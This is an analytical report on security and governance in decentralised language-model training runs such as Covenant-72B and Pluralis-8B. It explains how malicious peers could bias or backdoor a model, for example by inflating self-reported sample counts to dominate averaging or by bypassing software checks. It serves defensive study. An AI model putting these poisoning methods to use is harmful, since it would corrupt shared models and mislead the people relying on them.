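The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on servers with eight H100 GPUs each, spread over five countries. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) credits 30 sponsors, including companies and individual supporters. The servers shared a private network, so a stranger could not simply connect. A new server joined every few days, and the others stopped training for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. That delay is tolerable when every newcomer is a known sponsor, but in an open run an attacker could keep halting training by joining repeatedly.

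The run's automatic safeguards dealt with crashes. Each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any server that stayed silent for six. A server that sent false updates would have passed this check if it kept signaling on time.

The averaging method would also have made such a server hard to find. INTELLECT-1 used *ring all-reduce*, in which servers pass each slice of the update along, each adding its own numbers to a running total. Servers mostly receive totals rather than one another's updates, so they cannot check for outliers, and a malicious server could also alter the total before passing it on. The method therefore relied on the sponsors' honesty. In its next run, INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used volunteers' hardware only to generate answers and trained the model on its own cluster.

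Consilience was the first large run on Psyche, Nous Research's network for training over the internet. *Covenant-72B* classes it as a run with an allowlist. Nous Research's undated announcement, *The Next Phase of Psyche*, describes runs coordinated by programs on the Solana blockchain "with no human intermediary", but such programs can still restrict a run to listed participants. Nous Research also called Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever, though Covenant-72B has since overtaken it in model size. The announcement describes plans to use Psyche to compare training recipes for the company's next models and to build a version of its Hermes 4 model on a 36-billion-weight model from ByteDance, but it does not say who could contribute to these runs.

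Approving participants did not guarantee a good model. In tests by Covenant AI, a competitor, Consilience scored 24.2 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, about the same as guessing. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent. Nothing suggests that sabotage caused these low scores, and differences in training text and methods are more likely causes.

### Participation and results in Covenant-72B

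Covenant-72B is the largest completed run in the table that was open to strangers, though each peer was expected to have eight B200 GPUs. An average of 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the system combined updates from an average of 16.9 of them. The GPUs were computing about 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1 at its largest.

*Covenant-72B* reports at least 70 participants over the whole run. It calls this a lower bound because it counts numbered places on the subnet, and a place can pass to a new owner. But one person can also hold several places, so fewer than 70 independent people could have taken part.

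The finished model did about as well as two models of similar size from ordinary data centres:

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
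| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant AI ran all these tests with the same software, but the models were trained on different text. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023, so matching it does not put Covenant-72B near the best models of 2026. In the last phase of the run, peers trained on 14.2 billion tokens of selected text, over a quarter of which was instructions with answers. The organisers report that this phase improved results on the more complex tests and slightly worsened some of the simpler ones. Training on this selected text may therefore explain part of the small lead on MMLU.

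Participants supplied the computation, while the organisers directed the run. Fewer peers took part than planned, so the organisers held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer run. When the loss later stopped falling, they cut the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. The improvement suggests an ordinary tuning problem, though small, steady biases from malicious peers could also slow training. After the open run, the organisers fine-tuned the chat version separately.

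### What Covenant-72B shows about security

The run shows that paid strangers can train a useful model of this size without anyone wrecking it, but not how many tried to. A mean of 7.5 updates per round were left out of the average. If the selected peers used the standard amount of text, the run lasted roughly 5,500 rounds and left about 40,000 updates unused.

Some of these updates may have been good but left out for lack of room, since the system used at most 20 per round. But on average three of the 20 places were empty. If the validator filled places whenever it had acceptable updates, many of the others must have failed a check or scored badly.

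*Covenant-72B* mentions failed checks, low quality and suspected copying, but does not give the number of updates in each category. The 40,000 updates that the validator did not accept could include thousands of attacks or none. Attacks that fooled the validator would matter most, but this count excludes them because their updates would have been accepted.

Good benchmark scores make it unlikely that an attacker did large, general damage, but they do not rule out a backdoor. Organisers could learn more by secretly submitting harmful updates of their own to a copy of the run and counting how many the validator selected. Publishing the reason for each rejection would also help.

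### Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor

Covenant AI left Bittensor soon after finishing the model. The fullest account found, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run*, is a blog post by a company that sells blockchain infrastructure. It says Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, announced the departure on 10 April 2026 and sold about 37,000 TAO, worth some $10.2 million. Dare accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of holding centralised control over the network. The price of TAO fell by 20 to 28 per cent, depending on the period measured.

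The price of TAO affects security because Bittensor pays participants and charges entry in TAO, its own currency. When the price falls, honest peers earn less for the same work, and an attacker needs fewer dollars to pay registration fees or buy enough stake to become the leading validator.

According to an April post on BlockEden.xyz, community members restarted Covenant AI's three subnets from public code. The training subnet took the name Teutonic and announced a trillion-parameter run for the second half of May 2026. Because the post predates the run, it is evidence only of the plan. It also describes Covenant-72B's participants as using home internet connections, which is hard to reconcile with eight B200s per peer.

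If the account of the restart is right, the project could survive the loss of its main developer. But even with public code, participants in a restarted run still need a validator whose choice of updates they are willing to follow.

### Pluralis's first open run

Pluralis opened its pipelines to people with much smaller machines. Its first public run, Node0-7.5B, lasted over three weeks. Snewin reports 303 active participants, many with connections slower than 100 megabits per second. The run had over 1,700 GPUs, an average of between five and six per participant, so counting machines would greatly overstate the number of independent people.

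Averaging failed so often that some peers exchanged gradients with only a tenth of the others in their stage. Pluralis let training continue with partial averages and removed peers that failed twice in a row. So many ordinary failures would have made deliberate sabotage harder to recognise.

### Who could join Pluralis-8B

Pluralis trained its next model, Pluralis-8B, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and the run. For the first 5,000 steps, only Pluralis's own machines took part. After that, any volunteer could apply if they had at least 24 gigabytes of GPU memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, with a connection delay of no more than 80 milliseconds.

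Pluralis also limited the run to certain GPU models, excluding most data-centre GPUs to show that the system could work without them. Most volunteers may still not have been using home computers, since the median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, far more than a normal desktop. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says that its runs include rented cloud machines as well as GPUs in people's homes.

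The run had room for 60 volunteer machines at a time. Over its 40 days, 330 took part, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Volunteers sent over 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses, and Pluralis admitted machines from 208 of them. Those admitted waited a median of 5.8 hours. The system rejected 99.98 per cent of the requests, but 89 per cent of the rejections happened because the run was full, and waiting machines kept resending requests.

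Modified software, outdated software, blocked connections and invalid access tokens together accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of rejections. As with Covenant-72B, the figures do not show how many applicants were malicious, and a volunteer could modify the software for harmless reasons.

Pluralis-8B was permissionless under its technical rules. A program called the Authorizer applied the entry requirements automatically, but Pluralis could change them during the run and bar an identity. The Authorizer gave each admitted machine a signed pass that other machines could check without contacting Pluralis. The passes expired quickly, so Pluralis could exclude a machine by refusing to renew its pass.

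### What guarded Pluralis-8B

Pluralis kept the most sensitive jobs for itself. It ran the first stage of the seven-stage model, which receives the text, and the last, which computes the loss, so volunteers could hold only the five middle stages. Pluralis's machines also did all the averaging within each stage, so a volunteer could not send the others a false average, as it could in butterfly all-reduce, where equal peers do the averaging.

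Volunteers still ran most of the machines in the middle stages, with about 12 in each stage alongside four from Pluralis. An attacker who controlled nine of a stage's volunteer machines would have had a majority, enough to defeat a robust average even if Pluralis had used one. The Authorizer chose each machine's stage, which made it harder for an attacker to gather machines in one stage. But it assigned machines to stages that were short of capacity, while SENTINEL's guarantee requires random assignment.

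The averaging itself offered little protection. Every 20 steps, the machines in a stage averaged a changing 5 per cent of their weights, and each machine's influence depended on how many texts it had processed. In the published algorithm, each machine reports that number itself, with no upper limit. Suppose 15 honest machines have each processed 100 texts, and an attacker falsely reports 13,500. The attacker then gets

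13,500 / (13,500 + 1,500) = 90 per cent

of the influence on the average. Pluralis's monitoring might have noticed such a large number. Tripling the true number would be less conspicuous and would still raise the attacker's share from 6 to 17 per cent.

Another safeguard also depended on volunteers' honesty. Most newcomers spent 500 steps, or about seven hours, catching up before their weights counted. They received averages for 400 steps without processing any text, then processed real text for 100. But the newcomer's own software set its influence to zero during this time, so a volunteer who changed the software could skip the wait. A volunteer could also disable the rules that made a machine shut itself down if it produced invalid numbers or repeatedly failed to average.

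Pluralis therefore depended heavily on its check that volunteers were running unmodified software. Avraham and colleagues write that once a machine has joined, the operator has no privileged way to confirm that it does its assigned work. The owner controls the machine and might be able to alter the program after joining. The check would probably stop casual cheating but should not count as proof of correct training.

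### How Pluralis-8B held up

The run coped well with machines leaving. When many volunteers left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly but recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues suggest that an operator's decision, a cloud outage or a network fault could cause such an exit. If a single operator was responsible, that operator had held a large share of the 60 places, and an attacker with that share could do more harm than by leaving.

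The final loss was 2.41. Pluralis also trained the same kind of model on a conventional cluster, where the loss was slightly lower, but the comparison covers only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Unreliable machines and partial averages did little harm during that period, but the comparison did not test deliberate attacks.

The middle stages had 70 per cent of the run's computing power. If Pluralis's machines in those stages were like the ones it used at both ends, volunteers supplied about 44 per cent of the total.

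No individual volunteer had the model's full weights, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and saved regular copies of their weights. It could therefore have assembled the whole model, although Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has the full weights. It could also have restored an earlier copy if it had discovered an attack.

Pluralis lists another run, Pluralis-13B, from September 2026, which processed 62.4 billion tokens. It tested a new design in which peers send activations directly to one another instead of through central trainers. This removes a bottleneck, but it also removes the point where SENTINEL's verifiers monitored every message in its SWARM test. To use SENTINEL with the new design, Pluralis would have to place the checks elsewhere on the route. Pluralis says on its website that it is still carrying out open runs.

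### Macrocosmos's failed launch and Orion-100B

Macrocosmos has reported the clearest case of an attack on a large open pipeline. In June 2025, it opened IOTA on Bittensor to train a 15-billion-weight model in five stages. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B*, the company's own account, that the system failed almost immediately because of overload and "adversarial attacks", but does not describe the attacks or say how much of the failure they caused.

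Learn Bittensor reports that large pseudo-gradient values also disrupted Covenant AI's subnet one Christmas Day. Both incidents happened on a network that pays its participants and were obvious at the time. They are evidence that people probe open runs, but less obvious attacks would be much less likely to appear in such accounts.

After the failed launch, Macrocosmos went back to a model with 1.5 billion weights, split into three stages. It ran over 700 experiments between August 2025 and April 2026, then scaled up to Orion-100B. This is the largest model in the table, but its training run was not open to strangers. The run used 48 A100 GPUs from several providers, in five data centres within the United States. In Cruz's plan for later runs, untrusted participants come third, after mixed hardware and machines that providers can reclaim at short notice.

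The Orion-100B run was also very short. Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days to save money, when it had processed a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, a trillion tokens would take three and a half years. The GPUs were training for about 82 per cent of the time, which is evidence that a pipeline of this size can work over the internet, but the run provides no evidence about malicious peers.

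Cruz argues that Covenant-72B was open only in a technical sense, because a peer with eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, whereas one of Orion's GPUs costs as little as $1.25. Pipelines could therefore lower the cost of taking part, but outsiders could not yet join Orion. Macrocosmos also runs Train at Home, a smaller project that accepts untrusted consumer machines, which Cruz describes as a demonstration that needs more work before it can train large models at an acceptable speed and quality.

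## Do malicious peers limit who can train capable models outside data centres?

Covenant AI and Pluralis both say open training already works. *Covenant-72B* presents its run as a step towards making open participation, rather than access to large clusters, the normal way to scale up training. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is "no core technical blocker" to training with volunteers.

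Others see security as the main reason runs stay closed. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) lists Byzantine tolerance among five properties that large-scale open training needs, and found no system with all five. Long, who works for Pluralis, expects engineers to solve this, but he also calls checking gradients and activations a core problem, because people paid for computation have a reason to fake it.

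A third view is that shortages of computing power, bandwidth and money limit open training before malicious peers do. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that training frontier models over the internet is technically feasible, but that developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power to do it this decade. If so, even a perfect defence against malicious peers would leave open training runs far behind those of the largest companies.

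### A thousandfold gap

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For Covenant-72B, this gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²³ operations

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the same figure. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is roughly a thousand times as high, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

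| Model | Training operations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 times |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 times |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 80 times |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 140 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times |

The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are also Epoch AI estimates. Nobody has published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the current gap is unknown.

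The number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to a model's ability. Covenant-72B performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B with 57 per cent of the operations, probably because training data and methods had improved since 2023. But large companies also have access to better data and methods.

In *ImportAI 449*, Clark counts about 160 chips in the Covenant run, against tens to hundreds of thousands for a modern frontier model, and calls the result "a long way from the frontier". Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that open training is meant to challenge, but he has taken the field seriously since at least April 2025. That month, he predicted in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that there would be a distributed run with 70 to 100 billion weights by December, and the Covenant run was under way by then. He thinks distributed training could shift power from a few companies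 to a larger group, but only if it catches up. Until then, he can imagine many of the models on people's own devices coming from distributed training, while cloud services mostly run proprietary ones.

The gap is hard to close because computation is expensive. If the Covenant run lasted about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes, it took about 80 days. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour for eight B200s, 24 peers with eight each would have cost about $2.3 million. A thousand times as much computation at the same price would cost over $2 billion.

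### Can open runs catch up?

According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralised runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training has recently grown fivefold a year. At those rates, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of four each year, so a thousandfold gap would close in about five years, compared with Epoch AI's own figure of five and a half.

Compute has grown more slowly in the latest runs. By the same formula, Consilience used 2.9 × 10²³ operations in 2025, so Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they suggest that the earlier one may not continue.

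Bandwidth is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Training DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years if participants sent full gradients at every step over a typical home connection, which uploads at 60 megabits per second. Local steps and compression remove most of this traffic. Epoch AI estimates that heavier compression would let a run like INTELLECT-1 use 64 times as much computation, and that sending updates while training continues could increase this another fourfold. Together, these changes would bring the run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, near GPT-4's level.

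These methods make training less efficient, especially with many copies of the model. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one copy to eight was equivalent to dividing the amount of computation by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase had the same effect, training with 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as training on a single cluster.

The number of computers people would contribute is harder to predict. Folding@home is the largest volunteer project so far, and at its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Over 100 days, that would be 2 × 10²⁵ operations, again about the amount used to train GPT-4. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn against applying such figures directly to AI, because training a model is a very different computation from simulating proteins.

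Long thinks that volunteers alone will never be enough and that open training runs must pay people, as Bitcoin does. He estimates that Bitcoin miners used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times the power draw of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. From this he concludes that paid networks could far outgrow any single company.

Epoch AI starts from the same precedent but reaches a much smaller estimate. It values the Bitcoin network's equipment at about $30 billion, roughly the price of one gigawatt-scale AI data centre. Such a site could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times the total used to train Grok 4. The two estimates differ mainly because AI chips cost far more per watt than mining machines. Epoch AI's comparison is more useful here because participants would have to buy AI chips.

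The Bitcoin comparison also leaves out that mining is easier to secure than training. Anyone can check a miner's answer with one quick calculation, so the network can safely pay strangers. No check of a gradient is nearly as quick. Bitcoin therefore shows how much hardware people will supply when cheating is almost impossible, which is not yet true of training.

### How much does security matter?

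Epoch AI says that trust problems will not ultimately prevent training at scale. It explains how engineering can cope with unreliable machines, but gives no similar argument about dishonest participants.

Simple arithmetic supports its view, at least as far as computation goes. If the gap to the frontier shrinks fourfold a year, checks that doubled the computation needed for an open run would delay catching up by six months. Verde, which would take about 3.3 times the normal computing time on A100s, would delay it by ten months. Even checks this heavy make little difference compared with a thousandfold gap.

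But security also affects whether anyone would pay for such a run or trust the model. No existing defence can rule out a backdoor, and a frontier run would attract more capable attackers than the small runs so far have. A company with $2 billion to spend on training has little reason to accept that risk when it can rent the machines itself.

Security probably matters more below the frontier. Many organisations could afford a run the size of Orion-100B, but Macrocosmos still kept strangers out. Prime Intellect opened part of INTELLECT-2 to volunteers, then trained INTELLECT-3 centrally. Both companies may have had reasons other than security, such as speed, but neither has moved steadily towards openness.

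### Known organisations that pool their clusters

The easiest case is a company that trains a model across its own data centres, because it has to deal with faulty chips and intruders but not with computers run by strangers. Kryś and colleagues call this *distributed* training, and reserve *decentralised* for runs in which a community supplies the computers and nobody coordinates them centrally. OpenAI and Google have already trained single models across several data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run that would draw ten gigawatts across a dozen sites, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

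Several universities, companies or small states could also pool their clusters. They know one another, so a contract can settle which software each member runs, who may inspect the machines, and who pays for damage. It can also require identical hardware, which removes most of the rounding differences that make recomputation difficult. Occasional checks would still be worthwhile, because a member might have a dishonest employee or a hacked server, but the members don't need a protocol that works when nearly half of them are malicious.

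Contracts are particularly useful when members have private data, because such data weakens robust averaging and prevents outsiders from recomputing the work. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training may have an advantage with private data, because hospitals or governments could train a shared model without sending their records to anyone or across a border. Money and computing power limit these groups much more than malicious peers do.

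### Paid strangers with server GPUs

For this group, current defences allow runs like Covenant-72B, provided everyone trusts the validator. A run a thousand times larger would need either more peers or bigger ones. With 17,000 peers of the same size, a validator that tested five per round would reach each peer about once every 3,400 rounds, more than half the length of the Covenant run. The larger run would need far more validators, and somebody would have to make sure they were honest.

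Bigger peers would be easier to check, but each would need thousands of GPUs. Few owners have that many, and most of those that do are companies that could sign a contract. An open run that uses bigger peers to get closer to the frontier therefore has less need to accept anonymous participants.

### Volunteers with home machines

Training Pluralis-8B took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, an eighteenth of Covenant-72B's total, and volunteers supplied less than half of the computing power. If volunteers matched Folding@home's peak computing power for 100 days, they could perform about 800 times as many operations as Pluralis-8B took. Pluralis-8B had more applicants than places, though many of its machines were probably not in people's homes.

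Security is a more immediate limit for home volunteers than for the other groups. BTARD offers the strongest protection without a trusted party, but each peer must hold the whole model. In an ordinary setup with four-byte numbers, the weights, gradients and AdamW's two averages take 16 bytes per weight. A 24-gigabyte graphics card can therefore hold all of this for at most 1.5 billion weights, with no room for activations.

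Larger models need a pipeline, and no public pipeline run has yet been shown to withstand malicious volunteers. The organiser can reduce the risk by running the most sensitive parts itself, as Pluralis did, but then the size of the model depends partly on how many machines the organiser can afford. Having volunteers generate rollouts for a trusted trainer is safer, but the organiser stays in control and still needs a cluster.

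### Is wider access desirable?

People who welcome open training worry that a few companies could end up owning all the most capable models. In Long's example, if most students learned from AI tutors built on two or three models, the companies behind them could shape how a generation sees politics or history, and nobody outside could inspect the training data. Smaller countries would depend on models built under other countries' laws. Kryś and colleagues likewise say that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and nations from losing economic and political power.

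Long also argues that open training would reduce the overall danger from advanced AI. Companies would have less reason to race if the largest models came from cooperation, and participants would decide together how people could use a model. In the system Pluralis wants to build, nobody could extract the complete weights, so nobody could secretly retrain the model for harmful purposes.

A public recipe would remove the risk of poisoned models only if peers could also verify one another's work. Long says that publishing the recipe would be enough, because everyone would know the data and every change to the design. But a recipe describes only what peers are supposed to do. In the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues, an attacker controlling a single pipeline stage planted a backdoor during an otherwise normal training run.

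Those who fear wider access worry that a future model could help cause a catastrophe. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wants governments to keep the option of restricting AI development, even if they don't want to use it today. He thinks they need to be able to prevent a dangerous model from being trained, because deleting it afterwards would not be enough if nobody could prove that no copies remained. He lists distributed training among the developments that could take this ability away.

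The thousandfold gap in computation between Covenant-72B and Grok 4 is only partly reassuring, because a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match Grok 4 in about six years, and at the highest in less than two. The range is wide, and some improvements may not work over slow connections. But open runs could reach today's frontier abilities even if they never catch up with the largest companies.

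By then, the largest companies would have stronger models, which might help defend against weaker ones. Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised training stays far enough behind those companies and defences keep improving. They take no position on whether decentralised training is good overall.

### Rules written for a few large sites

Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much power and space. Many proposals for controlling AI depend on this. According to Epoch AI, decentralised training limits the size of model that these rules can reach if enforcement relies on finding large sites.

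Existing laws mostly set their thresholds by total training computation, so on paper, spreading a run over many homes makes no difference. The European Commission treats a model that can generate text, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Stricter European duties begin at 10²⁵, and a Californian law on frontier developers starts at 10²⁶. Covenant-72B used nearly five times the lower European threshold but only a twentieth of the higher one. Pluralis-8B stayed below all three thresholds.

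Enforcement is harder. Rahman concludes that rules based on the size of a site can miss a wealthy developer who secretly spreads a large run over many small sites. He thinks governments could catch such runs with a registry of AI chips, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice, but he expects monitoring internet traffic to help little.

The open runs described here are different because they advertise for participants. Covenant-72B left a public record on a blockchain, and Pluralis published its entry requirements. A regulator could easily learn that such a run existed. Stopping a run with participants in dozens of countries might be harder, and Rahman's registry would not cover ordinary workstations.

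Barnett considers stronger measures, such as lowering the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, which he acknowledges would be more intrusive, and restricting research that improves distributed training. Such restrictions could affect much of the work on compression and local steps, and could make it harder for universities to pool their computers, one of the uses that supporters value most.

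*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes Mueller's more sceptical position. He argues that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it as a general capability would require total control over distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. Kryś and colleagues are less pessimistic. They argue that export controls on chips remain useful because low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but developers still need just as many.

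### Who answers for a model with no single developer?

European law requires a model's *provider* to publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, among other duties. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and contracts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines as covering looser collaborations too.

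This probably works for the runs so far. Covenant AI and Pluralis each designed a run, chose the data and published the results, so either would be the natural coordinator, while someone who rented out eight GPUs for a week probably would not.

The rules would be harder to apply to a run with no organiser. The participants together might count as the provider, but a regulator cannot contact people it can identify only by their cryptographic keys. If a company later built the model into a product for the European market, the regulator could hold that company to the rules for AI systems. The model could still circulate freely outside such products.

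Providers of open-source models have fewer duties, unless they make money from the model, for example by charging for access. Covenant AI released its weights under an open licence. A model built to Long's design would almost certainly not qualify as open source, because nobody could download the complete model and users would need credentials, which participants earn by contributing computing power and can transfer to others.

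### Could weak defences serve as a brake?

Long calls the difficulty of stopping a collectively run model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of his proposal. A company can switch off its servers, but a model spread over thousands of computers keeps working as long as enough of them stay online, and owners who withdraw their computers lose income.

He points out that imperfect security would leave one way to stop a dangerous training run. If a network only spot-checked its peers and confiscated the deposits of those it caught, opponents of the run could keep joining, send false gradients and accept losing their deposits until training failed. Better Byzantine tolerance could make such a run harder to stop. If checks took little compute and were nearly perfect, this attack would no longer work, and physical measures such as cutting communication lines might be the only option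 left.

Stopping any current run would not require malicious peers. A court could order Covenant AI's leading validator to stop publishing its list of contributors, or Pluralis to stop renewing its passes. Others could restart a run from public code, as reportedly happened after Covenant AI left Bittensor, but a court could then order the new validator to stop too.

Sabotage would be an unreliable safety measure even against a network without an organiser. Participants could return to a saved copy of the model and admit only peers they knew. Sabotage also works only during training, so it would not affect a dangerous model that was already finished. Anyone with enough money could sabotage a run, including a competitor who wanted to ruin a harmless project. The weakness that allows sabotage would also let a quieter attacker plant a backdoor in a run that nobody was trying to stop.
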